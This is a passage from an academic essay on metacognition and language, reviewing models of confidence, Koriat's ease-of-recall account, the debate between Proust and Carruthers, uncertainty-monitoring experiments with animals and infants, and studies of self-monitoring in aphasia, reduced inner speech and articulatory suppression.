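The physiological evidence for the model is suggestive but not specific. *Decision-Making, Errors, and Confidence in the Brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) reports a brain-imaging study in which people judged which of two smells was more pleasant. In parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, activity increased with the difference between the smells on correct trials and decreased with it on errors, as the first network predicts. Activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex did not show this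 pattern and instead reflected how pleasant the smells were.

Fleming and Daw show that even a single-signal system produces the same pattern in confidence ratings. When the evidence is strong, only unusually large noise can cause an error, and it typically pushes the signal just past zero. The experimenter, who knows the strength of the evidence but not the signal, therefore sees low confidence on the errors that should have been easiest to avoid. The pattern fits Insabato's model, but it does not show that the brain has a separate monitor.

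Other models have no separate monitor. Insabato also simulated a task with a third option that always brings a small reward, and a single network was enough because the safe option competed with the other two. Berlemont et al. (2020) found that one network could reproduce the relations between each participant's accuracy, response times and confidence. The network also explained why people responded faster after a trial on which they had been confident. In such models, activity left over from one decision affects the next, so the network does not need to store a judgement about how the first decision went.

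### Ease of recall as a cue

When Ana answers a question about *Middlemarch*, nobody can measure the strength of her evidence as they could if she were watching moving dots. The psychologist Asher Koriat, who developed the best-known account of where confidence comes from in such cases, argues that people infer what they know from how the attempt to remember goes. If something comes to mind quickly, along with several details, they feel that they know the answer. According to an older view, people have direct access to their memory stores, so they can detect that a name is there before they retrieve it.

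People usually make the inference quickly and unconsciously, and notice only the resulting feeling. They don't have to think "that came easily, so it's probably right". If quick recall has often been followed by success, the brain could come to produce more confidence whenever recall is quick.

In experiments that Koriat published in 1993, people studied nonsense strings of letters, tried to recall them, and then judged how likely they were to recognise each string later. Their judgements rose with the number of letters they produced, whether or not the letters were correct. The judgements were still informative because most of the letters people produced were correct. If people had been checking their memory stores directly, the wrong letters should not have raised their judgements in the same way. Koriat's account, in which these feelings depend on how much comes to mind, explains why they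 are often accurate but sometimes mislead.

The feelings mislead when something other than knowledge makes an answer come easily. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay showed this by having people read a list of names before answering general-knowledge questions. When the list contained a plausible but wrong answer, people later gave that answer faster, more often and with more confidence. If Ana had just been reading about Jane Austen, she would have thought of Austen more easily when her friend asked about *Middlemarch*, and she might have felt no unease.

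Koriat also distinguishes between confidence that comes from the experience of remembering and confidence that comes from a person's beliefs. Ana may doubt her answer because she believes she is bad at questions about Victorian novels, and she needs a concept of knowing or remembering to have that belief. She can experience slow recall without such a concept. The two sources of confidence probably mix in daily life, so a sensible confidence rating does not show which of them produced it.

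Ease of recall can serve as the confidence signal in Fleming and Daw's model. In both accounts, the signal is useful only to the extent that it correlates with being correct, and a person needs to estimate how strong that correlation is. Fleming and Daw show that a wrong estimate makes people systematically over- or underconfident. For example, someone who overestimates how reliable easy recall is will be too confident in answers that come easily, even if those answers are correct more often than her other ones.

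### Feelings that evaluate a process

Joëlle Proust, one of the dualists from the first section, argues that Ana's feeling evaluates her search for the name without representing the search as mental. The feeling is positive or negative, has a certain strength, and inclines her to keep searching, stop or answer. In Proust's comparison, Ana registers that the question is answerable, or that it isn't, much as an animal sees a branch as something to grasp. She needs no concept of memory or of herself to do so.

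Proust gives several reasons for distinguishing such feelings from thoughts about thoughts. Ana can have a feeling of knowing only about a question she is trying to answer. She can believe that a friend knows who wrote *Middlemarch* without trying to answer the question herself, but she cannot *feel* his search for the name going well. Thoughts about thoughts can be nested, as in "he thinks that I think it was Austen", but feelings cannot. A feeling can also persist after a person learns it is mistaken. Ana may know that she has just been reading about Austen and still feel that "Austen" sounds right.

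Proust's point about feelings can hold even if people judge themselves and others with similar calculations, as in Fleming and Daw's model, because those calculations can have different inputs. Ana's confidence system receives signals from her own vision and her own preparation to move, but it receives no corresponding signals from another person's brain.

Peter Carruthers and others object that none of this is thinking about thought. Suppose Ana is unsure which way the dots moved, feels anxious about answering and chooses a safe option. On their view, she has a weak belief about the dots and a bad feeling about answering. Both concern the world and what to do in it. The feeling results from a mental process, but that does not make it a representation of that process. Similarly, breathlessness carries information about the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but a breathless runner is not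 thinking about carbon dioxide.

In Insabato's first network, the signal carries information about the decision process as well as about the smell. The same mixture of smells leads to a higher firing rate when the network classifies it correctly than when noise leads to an error. One version of the objection, that these signals register only how difficult the stimulus is, is therefore too simple. The difference in firing rate gives Proust a reason to call the signal an evaluation of a process, but it doesn't show that anything in the network represents the process as a process.

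Proust accepts this, so her remaining disagreement with Carruthers is largely about the word "metacognition", as discussed in the first section. Both accept that a signal can evaluate a decision and change behaviour without being a thought that one may be wrong, and Bermúdez can accept it too. These mechanisms are therefore not evidence against the vehicle claim.

### Errors that leave no signal

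The mechanisms described so far are good at finding slips. When a typist hits the wrong key, the signal from her intention conflicts with the signal from her movement. These mechanisms also work for many errors of perception, if some evidence arrives late or along a separate pathway, and for errors of memory in which the wrong name comes to mind slowly or alongside a competing one. In each case, the cause of the error leaves some of the monitor's evidence unaffected.

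Wordless checks miss errors whose cause affects both the original judgment and the signal used to check it. In an optical illusion, looking again usually gives the same wrong result, and the person becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Common misconceptions have a similar effect on memory. If Ana had always heard people name Austen as the author of *Middlemarch*, the name would come to her immediately, with no difficulty in recall to make her doubt it. She would need outside evidence, such as a library catalogue or her friend's surprise.

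Faulty inferences are a different problem, because a signal that reflects only how easily each statement comes to mind would not reveal that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Suppose Ana defends her answer that Austen wrote *Middlemarch* by arguing that all of Austen's novels are about provincial life, and so is *Middlemarch*. Both premises come to mind easily and may well be true, and the conclusion matches what she already believed. Doubting the weaker premise would not help, because the conclusion doesn't follow even if both are true, since other novelists could have written about provincial life too.

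Wordless signals may sometimes respond to bad reasoning. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Wim De Neys and colleagues found in 2013 that people who gave this wrong answer were less confident than when they solved a similar problem with no tempting wrong answer. At some level, they had apparently detected that their reasoning was poor, even though they did not correct it. However, the participants could all speak, and they may have noticed something odd about the puzzle's wording.

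A doubt of this kind can make someone check her reasoning, but she can't locate the fault from the doubt alone. The same is true of the total that Insabato's second network receives and of the missing food in Ana's plan for the party. A separate signal for each step would help if one step felt uncertain. To check the argument about provincial life, Ana has to keep the two premises distinct and ask whether both could be true while the conclusion was false. She might do this simply by remembering that George Eliot also wrote about provincial life, which is a thought about a novelist, not about her own reasoning. But she needs to represent the content of the premises and the conclusion, and none of the signals in these models does that.

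## Do animals and infants monitor their own minds?

A system without language could, in principle, register that one of its decisions was uncertain. Animals and infants can't say how sure they are, so experimenters usually give them a task they sometimes get wrong and add another response, such as skipping the trial or betting on the answer. A subject that mainly skips the trials it would have got wrong meets the usual standard for metacognition in the broad sense. But Robert Hampton (2009) points out in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* that this standard concerns only behaviour. An animal could meet it by monitoring its own memory, or by learning that certain pictures are hard.

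### Skipping, betting and waiting

The first subject was Natua, a bottlenosed dolphin in Florida. In a 1995 study, J. David Smith and his colleagues trained him to press one paddle when he heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and another when he heard any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. He often mistook tones just below 2,100 Hz for the higher one. They then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. Natua rarely pressed it after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. *Inaugurating the Study of Animal Metacognition*, a retrospective on the study, notes that humans also decline trials near their threshold. Smith told the University at Buffalo that Natua wavered between the paddles when he was unsure, and swam fast enough to raise a bow wave when he was certain.

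A tone is something in the outside world, so Natua may have been responding to the tone and not to his own uncertainty. A memory test makes this kind of explanation less likely. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed monkeys a picture and then made them wait. Before the test pictures appeared, the monkeys could choose to take the test, which earned a favourite food if they picked the right picture, or decline it for a guaranteed but less attractive food. On a third of the trials they had to take the test, and they were less accurate on these than on the tests they chose.

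An invented example shows why this comparison matters. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will get 70% of the compulsory tests right. If it declines tests at random, it will also get 70% of the tests it chooses to take right. But if it declines half of the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, its accuracy on the rest rises to 81%. Such an improvement means that the monkey's choice depends on something connected with its memory on that trial. Hampton's monkeys also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when he had shown them no picture to remember.

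Monkeys can also judge an answer after giving it. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had rhesus macaques bet tokens on their answers before learning whether they were right. A high bet won three tokens after a correct answer and lost three after a wrong one, while a low bet always won one. The monkeys bet high more often when they had answered correctly. In a second experiment, they learned to request hints on problems they otherwise had to solve by trial and error. The hint requests are weaker evidence of self-monitoring than the bets, because a monkey could learn to ask for help whenever a problem looked unfamiliar.

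Rats can express confidence by how long they wait for a reward. In the experiment that Insabato's model was built to explain, Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) had rats sort mixtures of two smells and then wait for a possible reward. The rats waited longest after correct choices on easy mixtures, shortest after errors on those same mixtures, and an intermediate time on difficult mixtures. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired after an error on an easy mixture, before the rat could have learned the outcome. In a later study of rats, *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, waiting time reflected confidence much more accurately than reaction time did.

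### Learned responses to difficult trials

Hampton's 2009 review describes three ways Natua could have used the third paddle without monitoring his own uncertainty. He could have learned that pressing the usual paddles rarely brought a reward when the tone was around 2,090 Hz. He could have learned to press the third paddle whenever he noticed himself wavering. Or he may have pressed it because, on a difficult trial, neither of the other two attracted him strongly.

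To test whether an animal has merely learned to avoid certain stimuli, experimenters change the stimuli. If Natua had learned only about particular tones, he would have had to relearn the task with tones around 3,100 Hz. After betting on perceptual judgements, Kornell and colleagues' monkeys immediately bet sensibly on a new perceptual task and on a memory task. Hampton's monkeys saw new pictures every day, and Templer and Hampton found in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (2011) that monkeys' use of the decline response carried over to several further tests. A monkey that had only learned which pictures to avoid would not behave like this.

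But a rule about the monkey's own behaviour could carry over to new tasks. Kornell's monkeys answered more slowly when they were wrong and when they were about to bet low, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer would succeed on a new task straight away. Hampton's 2001 design deals with this better, because the monkeys had to accept or decline the test before it appeared, when they had nothing to hesitate over and no test picture competing for their attention. Hampton considers whether a monkey might notice from its posture or general arousal that it had been inattentive. However, this would explain why monkeys declined when they had been shown no picture to remember only if seeing a picture is what makes them attentive.

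The psychologist Mike Le Pelley argued in 2012 that simple reinforcement learning could explain much of this behaviour. An animal receives fewer rewards and more penalties on difficult trials, so it comes to prefer the response that avoids those trials. Smith and others had already tried to prevent such learning by delaying the feedback. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) explain in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that the animals received all their rewards and penalties together after several trials, which made it hard to connect a penalty with the trial that caused it. Some monkeys still avoided the difficult trials.

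Delayed feedback weakens the connection between difficulty and penalty without removing it. A set with many difficult trials still brings more penalties than a set with few, so an animal could in principle learn from the totals, though probably slowly. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, accept that associative learning could account for the results of some designs but think it explains several of the most important ones poorly. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain how nonhuman primates behave in these tasks.

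One version of Le Pelley's explanation is compatible with self-monitoring. Rewards could teach a monkey to decline a test when its memory is weak, just as they could teach it to decline when a red light is on. Hampton similarly argues that a private signal may control behaviour by the same rules as a light. The monkey would then have learned by association what to do about a weak memory, but it would still need to detect that the memory was weak. Controls for associative learning therefore matter most when they show which signal the animal is responding to.

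Another way to exclude learning during the experiment is to test each animal once. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys watched a person appear to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw where the food went tended to go to the right place. Those whose view was blocked tended to go to a central spot where they could check both hiding places, but they seldom chose it when they could not have checked from there. The monkeys had no earlier experience of the apparatus, so they had not learned which choices it rewarded. They did have a lifetime of experience in looking for things they had not seen.

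Competing responses could also explain why animals look into tubes. A monkey that knows where the food is may reach for it at once, and one that doesn't know may look around because nothing else attracts it. If this were the whole explanation, more attractive food should make the animals reach sooner and look less. Subias and colleagues report that neither apes nor macaques showed this pattern, and that apes looked more when they already knew where the better food was. The result counts against a simple competition between responses, but the apes may just have enjoyed looking at the food.

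Differences between species are harder to interpret. Pigeons have not reliably succeeded in these tasks, although they learn readily from rewards. Tufted capuchin monkeys have given mixed results. They learned to use an "intermediate" response for displays of dots that were neither sparse nor dense, but they rarely used an "uncertain" response that let them skip a trial. Subias and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that macaques treat "uncertain" as just another category. However, the capuchins earned food for a correct "intermediate" response and nothing for an "uncertain" one, and they seem unusually tolerant of risk, so they may have felt as uncertain as macaques do but preferred to gamble.

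### Infants who ask for help

Experimenters can test infants with far less training than most laboratory monkeys receive. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider adapted the rats' waiting task for 18-month-olds. The infants watched someone hide a toy and, after a delay, chose where to look for it. They persisted longer when they had chosen correctly.

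Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, gave infants a way to avoid choosing. They tested 80 children of about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and 3 to 12 seconds later the child pointed to a box. On some trials a curtain blocked the child's view of the hiding, so the child could only guess. Half of the children had learned during training that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The other half had no such help.

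When they pointed, the children who could ask for help chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The two groups gave correct answers on about the same share of all trials, but the children who could ask gave fewer wrong ones, so they seem to have asked mostly when they would otherwise have made a mistake. If they had simply been more motivated, they should have given more correct answers.

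The difference in accuracy remained on trials in which the children had seen the toy go in, where the two groups scored 69% and 57%. It therefore did not come only from avoiding the trials with the curtain, on which the training had taught the children to ask for help. The 21 children with enough data for the comparison also asked for help more often after longer delays. Each child had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and requests did not increase over the session, so the children had little opportunity to learn from rewards which delays to avoid.

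Goupil and colleagues also considered whether the children turned to their parents automatically when they could not think of an answer. Some children in the group without help turned to a parent, but no more often on difficult trials. This evidence is only partly convincing, because those children had never learned that turning to a parent was useful. The children who had learned this might still have turned to a parent by default whenever no box attracted them.

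Results also varied widely between children. Fourteen of the 40 who could ask for help never did, and they chose correctly only 56% of the time. The experimenters excluded another 51 children, including 21 who did not point to a box during training. The children who never asked for help tended to know fewer words, but the difference was not statistically significant and might reflect how well they understood the task. The experiment cannot rule out that early language helps, since 20-month-olds already understand some of what adults tell them.

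Other experiments suggest that selective requests for information start earlier. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, 2020) studied 30 infants aged 12 months, who could not yet talk or point. The infants looked to the better-informed of two adults, and did so selectively when they needed information. Outside the laboratory, children do not seem to ask very often. Toddlers in *Growing Communicators* tried to get information or help about five times an hour, in just over 8% of the interactions they started. Older children still have difficulty putting their ignorance into words. *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (Kim, Paulus and colleagues, 2016) found that three- and four-year-olds judged their ignorance fairly accurately when deciding whether to inform someone else, but overrated their knowledge when asked directly.

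### Strong and weak beliefs

Carruthers explains the animal experiments the same way he explains the feelings that Proust calls metacognitive. He accepts that animals do more than react to stimuli, but he thinks beliefs and desires about the *world*, some stronger than others, are enough to explain the animals' behavior.

In Kornell's betting task, for example, suppose the monkey thinks there is a probability p that it touched the right picture. A high bet wins three tokens if the monkey is right and loses three if it is wrong, so it brings 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average. That is more than the single token from a low bet only if p is above two thirds. A monkey that wants tokens should therefore bet high when it is fairly confident that it touched the right picture and low otherwise. Here p measures how strongly the monkey believes something about a picture, and the monkey does not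 have to represent p as a fact about its own mind.

The same reasoning applies to waiting rats. Suppose that a rat starts with a probability c of having chosen correctly, and that a reward for a correct choice comes after a random delay with an average of τ seconds. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, so that a long wait does not make the reward any more or less imminent, the odds that the reward is still coming after t seconds are

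c / (1 − c) × exp(−t/τ).

The rat should leave when these odds are no longer worth its time. If the average delay is two seconds and the rat leaves when the chance of a reward falls to 30%, it will wait about 7.6 seconds if it started out 95% confident, but only about 2.5 seconds if it started out 60% confident. Its waiting time therefore tracks its confidence, even though the calculation concerns only whether a reward will arrive.

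*Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* also describes waiting time as directly reflecting how strongly a subject expects a reward. In *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm*, rats stayed an average of 173 milliseconds longer at a spout that delivered rewards more often, even on unrewarded trials. Differences in reward alone can therefore affect how long a rat waits. They cannot fully explain the experiment with smells, because the rats waited for different times after correct and wrong choices on the same mixture. But a rat that smelled the mixture slightly differently on the two occasions would also have had different expectations of reward.

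Neither transfer to new tasks nor delayed feedback counts against Carruthers's account. If animals act according to how strong their beliefs are, they should be able to do so in any task in which they have beliefs, and they do not need feedback after every trial. His account is harder to apply when the monkey has to decide before it sees the test, because there is not yet a picture that it could believe to be the right one. He could say that the monkey is anxious about the test because it has only a weak belief, or none, about which picture it saw earlier. Subias and colleagues describe a similar proposal about information-seeking from him and his co-authors, in which ignorance causes curiosity and the animal simply acts on that curiosity.

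Two sets of experiments are a problem for the simplest version of this account, on which the belief that guides a monkey's answer also determines how much it bets on that answer. When Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated parts of monkeys' frontal cortex, the monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered just as well. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues found that the contrast of the pictures affected monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. If a single belief controlled both the answer and the bet, it is hard to see why only the bet would change.

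Carruthers could reply that a monkey's expectation of reward has separate causes. A high-contrast picture might raise the expectation directly, and the deactivated regions might be needed to make the monkey cautious when its belief is weak. This is plausible, but his account then needs a separate process that evaluates the answer, much like the second signal in Fleming and Daw's model. The experiments are therefore good evidence that monkeys have such a process. They don't show that it represents beliefs *as* beliefs, and Carruthers can still say that it produces only an expectation of food or a feeling about taking the test.

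### Using uncertainty and representing it

The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes between being in a state, such as uncertainty, and knowing that one is in it. The experiments suggest that macaques, rats and infants use their own uncertainty. The evidence is strongest for rhesus monkeys, which have succeeded in many designs with different controls. None of the experiments shows that the subject represents itself as uncertain, because a signal that changes what the subject expects or does would be enough to explain each result.

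Even researchers who say that monkeys introspect may mean something modest. Hampton's 2009 review tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation for his own experiment's results, and Hampton (2019) writes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. The 2009 review describes three ways this could work. The monkey might detect only that some memory is present, without being aware of what it is about. It might recall an image of the picture and respond to how vivid it is. Or it might remember the occasion when it saw the picture. The first possibility would be enough to explain the results, and it would imply little else about the monkey's mind.

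Researchers have recently studied which signals monkeys use to judge their own memory. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six male monkeys took two kinds of memory test. One favoured keeping a picture in mind during a delay, and the other favoured recognising it as familiar when it reappeared. The monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test. Their judgements were most accurate at the test in the task that favoured familiarity, as would be expected if seeing the picture prompts the feeling of familiarity. The accurate judgements during the delay are more relevant here, because the monkeys could not have based them on how familiar a test picture looked. Even so, they indicate only that the monkeys had access to some signal from memory.

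Whether a signal is private or public doesn't settle whether an animal that uses it is monitoring its own mind. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* reports that three chimpanzees moved their hands back and forth between the options more often when a choice was difficult. An observer could see this as well as the chimpanzee could, so on Hampton's view it would not count as a private cue. But people also use their own hesitation to judge how sure they are. A person who noticed her hand wavering and concluded "I don't know this one" would be representing her own ignorance, even though her evidence was public. An animal could also respond to a private signal without representing its ignorance.

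Goupil and colleagues make the stronger claim that because the infants communicated their uncertainty, they must have been conscious of it and must have formed metacognitive representations. But a child can communicate a state without representing it, as a hungry baby does when it cries. In Rosenthal's terms, a request for help may express uncertainty without reporting it. The child may want the toy and have learned that looking at a parent is a good way to get it when no box seems right. This would explain the result without the child having a thought such as "I have forgotten where it is".

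Gweon and Schulz found somewhat stronger evidence of self-representation in 16-month-olds who could not make a toy work. The infants asked for help more often when the evidence suggested that they were causing the failure, and tried another toy more often when it suggested that the toy was broken. They apparently distinguished a fault in themselves from a fault in the world. However, the fault in themselves was in what they did with the toy, and an infant can recognise that its *action* is failing without thinking that it has a false belief.

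Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues tested something closer to belief revision. As Subias and colleagues describe the experiment, chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes, one holding a larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show new windows, whose lenses could make the other reward look larger. When the new view conflicted with their choice, chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. In another version, the conflict came from a partner who pointed to the other box. Children of both ages then tended to check, while the chimpanzees ignored the partner.

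When the chimpanzees checked, they may have thought their first belief was false, but they could also have been responding to a conflict between two views of the same boxes. Both views were about the size of a reward, and a creature can try to find out which reward is larger without representing either view as its own belief. The children's response to disagreement is more suggestive, because Davidson thought that people learn the difference between what they believe and what is true by interpreting one another. But the experiment does not establish that language explains why the children and chimpanzees behaved differently. The chimpanzees may not have seen their partners as a useful source of information, and a child might check again just because someone else's choice made her less confident about the reward.

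## What happens to self-monitoring when language is missing or blocked?

Unlike monkeys and infants, many adults who have lost part of their language can follow an instruction such as "show me how sure you are" and answer by pointing. Researchers have also studied adults who say they have little inner speech, adults using their inner speech for another task, and children who may be too young to have inner speech. Most of these studies measured memory or reasoning, and only a few asked people to judge their own performance.

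### Confidence in people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually a stroke. Its effect on self-monitoring is hard to test because direct tests of self-awareness tend to demand good verbal skills, as *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia* (Dean, Della Sala and colleagues, 2017) points out. *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech* (Langland-Hassan, Gauker and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of the talking by using the kind of betting task that psychologists use with animals.

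One study compared nine people with aphasia with 11 people of similar age and education who had never had it. People who speak with difficulty can still have good inner speech, so the experimenters tested inner speech first. Participants saw 40 pairs of pictures, such as a box and some socks, and indicated silently whether the names rhymed. Someone who guessed would get about 20 right. The people with aphasia averaged 21, and the control group averaged 37. When an experimenter said pairs of words aloud, the people with aphasia judged 8.7 out of 10 correctly, so they could still recognise a rhyme when they heard one.

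In the main task, participants saw five pictures and touched the four that belonged together. They then touched a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show how confident they were. Finally, they could take one token and move on, or try to pick another picture that belonged with the four. They won three tokens for a correct pick and lost three for a wrong one, the same stakes that Kornell's monkeys faced.

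The trials were of three kinds, with 15 of each. In one kind, the four pictures shared a visible feature, such as being right triangles. In another, they belonged to one setting, such as gardening. The third kind used more abstract categories. For example, a tree, an elephant, a fish and a bird are all living beings, but a curved orange vase is not.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they sorted any of the three kinds. They also judged their own sorting about equally well for shapes and settings. For the abstract categories, however, the people with aphasia chose a fitting face (a smile after a correct answer, or one of the other two faces after a wrong one) on only 70% of trials, compared with 88% for the control group. Langland-Hassan and colleagues got the same two percentages when they scored the bets this way.

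This is the most direct evidence that people with impaired inner speech monitor themselves less well, and it supports the aid claim. But people can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose one person sorts 12 of the 15 trials correctly and always touches the smiling face. She scores 80%, although her ratings don't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Another person also gets 12 right, but touches the smiling face after only nine of them and never after an error. She scores 80% too, although her ratings are very informative and she is only overcautious. The lower score in aphasia could therefore reflect poor sensitivity, too much caution, or both. Mild caution is probably not the whole explanation, since the gap hardly shrank when the experimenters gave the neutral face half credit on every trial.

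Another weakness is that the experiment had no control group of stroke patients with intact language. Arellano, Soto and colleagues report preliminary results in *Metacognition of language and domain-general abilities after stroke* that show why this matters. In the first week after a stroke, patients with damage to the left side of the brain, which usually handles language, made fitting confidence judgements on 74% of trials in a set of mostly nonverbal tests. Patients with damage to the right side did so on 78% of trials, and people without brain damage on 88%. Most of the loss therefore appeared in both patient groups. The small difference between those groups means little, because only four patients had left-sided damage and the researchers had not selected them for aphasia. Still, a stroke may harm self-monitoring by some route other than language loss.

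A general effect of stroke would not easily explain why Langland-Hassan's participants had trouble only with abstract categories. He and his colleagues suggest that when someone finds the right group, a phrase such as "living beings" may come to mind, and they take this as a sign of success. With shapes or gardening tools, a mental picture can serve as the sign instead. People who can't produce the phrase lose that sign but may still sort correctly.

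On this explanation, the phrase might indicate only that the answer came easily, as the cues that Koriat studied do. It need not mean anything about the person's own mind. The experiment would then show that words supply one of the signals for procedural monitoring, but not that they carry second-order thoughts.

### Reasoning in severe aphasia

Langland-Hassan and colleagues chose people who understood language fairly well, so their participants could still think in sentences. A stricter test of the vehicle claim would require someone who has lost grammar as well as speech.

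The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues are the best-known defenders of the view that thought survives the loss of language. They argued in 2024 that language is for communication and that thinking does not depend on it. Lupyan et al. (2026) disagree, but their paper *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* summarises part of the evidence for this view. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes becomes active when people hear or read sentences, but not when they do nonverbal tasks that involve working with numbers, interpreting actions or thinking about what other people believe.

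Lupyan et al. reply that separate brain areas can still depend on one another. Vision is not a linguistic process, but hearing a word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible. People may also process grammar in specialised areas because they have had so much practice with it. And people with aphasia do worse on some tasks that seem nonverbal, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems and noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

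These difficulties are evidence that language helps with some kinds of thinking, but they do not show that it is necessary. A stroke that destroys language often damages neighbouring tissue too, so a patient may fail a task for some other reason. Success is more informative, because a single patient who can do a task without grammar shows that the task does not require it.

The ability to think about beliefs appears to survive severe language loss. Lupyan et al. accept that adults with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty understanding other minds, citing work by Michael Siegal and Rosemary Varley. In 2000, Varley and Siegal described a man with aphasia so severe that he could barely understand or produce sentences. He could still work out what a person with a false belief would think.

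This counts heavily against the vehicle claim for natural language. Bermúdez counts attributing a false belief as thinking about a thought, and his argument applies equally to one's own thoughts and other people's. He could answer that the man still knew many single words, or that he reached the right answers without conscious reflection. But single words do not display the structure that Bermúdez says requires sentences, and it would be odd to deny that an adult who deliberately solves such a puzzle is thinking consciously. Like any case of an adult who has lost language, this one cannot count against the acquisition claim or the mentalese version of the vehicle claim.

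False-belief tests also do not measure how well people can tell when they themselves are mistaken. Someone who can work out that another person is mistaken may still be bad at this.

### Adults who report little inner speech

Some healthy adults say they rarely or never talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) gave a questionnaire to 1,037 people and invited back some who had scored high or low on inner speech. The final groups, of 47 and 46 people, did four tasks online.

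From lists of five unrelated words, the people with less inner speech recalled 3.7 in the right position, compared with 4.2 for the other group. They also made more mistakes when judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. In both tasks the difference disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud, so performance seems to depend on using words, whether silently or aloud.

The groups did equally well when they had to alternate between adding three and subtracting three with nothing on the screen to remind them which came next, a task that requires keeping track of what one has just done. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people with little inner speech have other ways of reminding themselves. The groups also did equally well at deciding whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

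None of the four tasks asked people how confident they were, so the study did not measure metacognition in the sense that matters here. Its closest measure was a set of questions about habits. People with less inner speech said they less often mentally replayed past conversations and thought about what they might have said. This could mean that they reflect less on themselves, but people who think in words are more likely to report replaying conversations, and someone might regret a tactless remark without replaying it.

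Researchers also dispute whether anyone lacks inner speech altogether, a condition Nedergaard and Lupyan named "anendophasia". Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts their results but calls the conclusion that some people have no inner speech unfounded. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* treats the absence of inner speech as a matter of experience, so the question is whether people describe their experience faithfully.

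The questionnaire measures how often people use inner speech, not whether they can. Langland-Hassan's participants with aphasia were close to guessing when they judged rhymes silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan's group with less inner speech judged at least 78% of each kind of pair correctly, though nearly half of them named the pictures aloud. Most of this group could presumably form a silent sentence if they needed one, so their self-monitoring doesn't test the vehicle claim. A test would need people with no inner speech, who Fernyhough thinks probably exist.

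### Keeping the inner voice busy

Experimenters can also interfere with inner speech for a few minutes. In articulatory suppression, participants repeat a syllable or short sequence aloud while doing another task. If they do worse on that task than they do with an equally distracting nonverbal activity, language was probably helping. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* reports that the repeated material varies widely between experiments, which makes results harder to compare.

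Bastian, Lerique and colleagues (2017), in *Language facilitates introspection*, used the method to study whether people notice that their minds have wandered. Students watched digits appear one at a time and pressed a key for every digit except 3. They pressed a different key whenever they caught themselves thinking about something else. In some blocks they repeated "a-b-c" aloud in time with a metronome, in others they tapped a foot to the same beat, and in the rest they did neither.

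The 25 students included in the analysis caught their minds wandering an average of 2.0 times while repeating "a-b-c", compared with 3.0 times while tapping a foot and 3.0 times while doing neither. Their minds seem to have wandered about as often in all three conditions. When the experimenters interrupted to ask, students said they had been off task 34% of the time with "a-b-c", 40% with foot tapping and 38% with neither, and these percentages do not differ significantly. Even if the drop from 38% to 34% was real, it would have reduced the average number of catches only from 3.0 to about 2.7.

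This experiment measured a demanding kind of self-monitoring. To report that her mind has wandered, a student has to notice what she was thinking about; sensing that the task is difficult would not be enough. The result supports the aid claim, but not overwhelmingly. When the experimenters interrupted students who were daydreaming and asked how aware of it they had been, the answers did not differ significantly between conditions. The result also gives little support to the vehicle claim, because students still caught themselves twice on average. Repeating "a-b-c" makes inner speech difficult but may still allow a brief word such as "oops".

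Two further experiments by Bastian and colleagues had similar results but are harder to interpret. In one, people responded to a mixture of words and pictures. As the share of words rose from a third to two thirds, the share of daydreams they had been aware of rose from 36% to 47%. They did not report more inner speech, however, so it is unclear how the words had this effect. In the other, 69 people answered questions on their phones at random moments during the day. They were more often aware of their daydreams when they had been thinking in clear words, while vivid images and sounds made no significant difference. But being aware of a thought may also make it easier to report its words afterwards.

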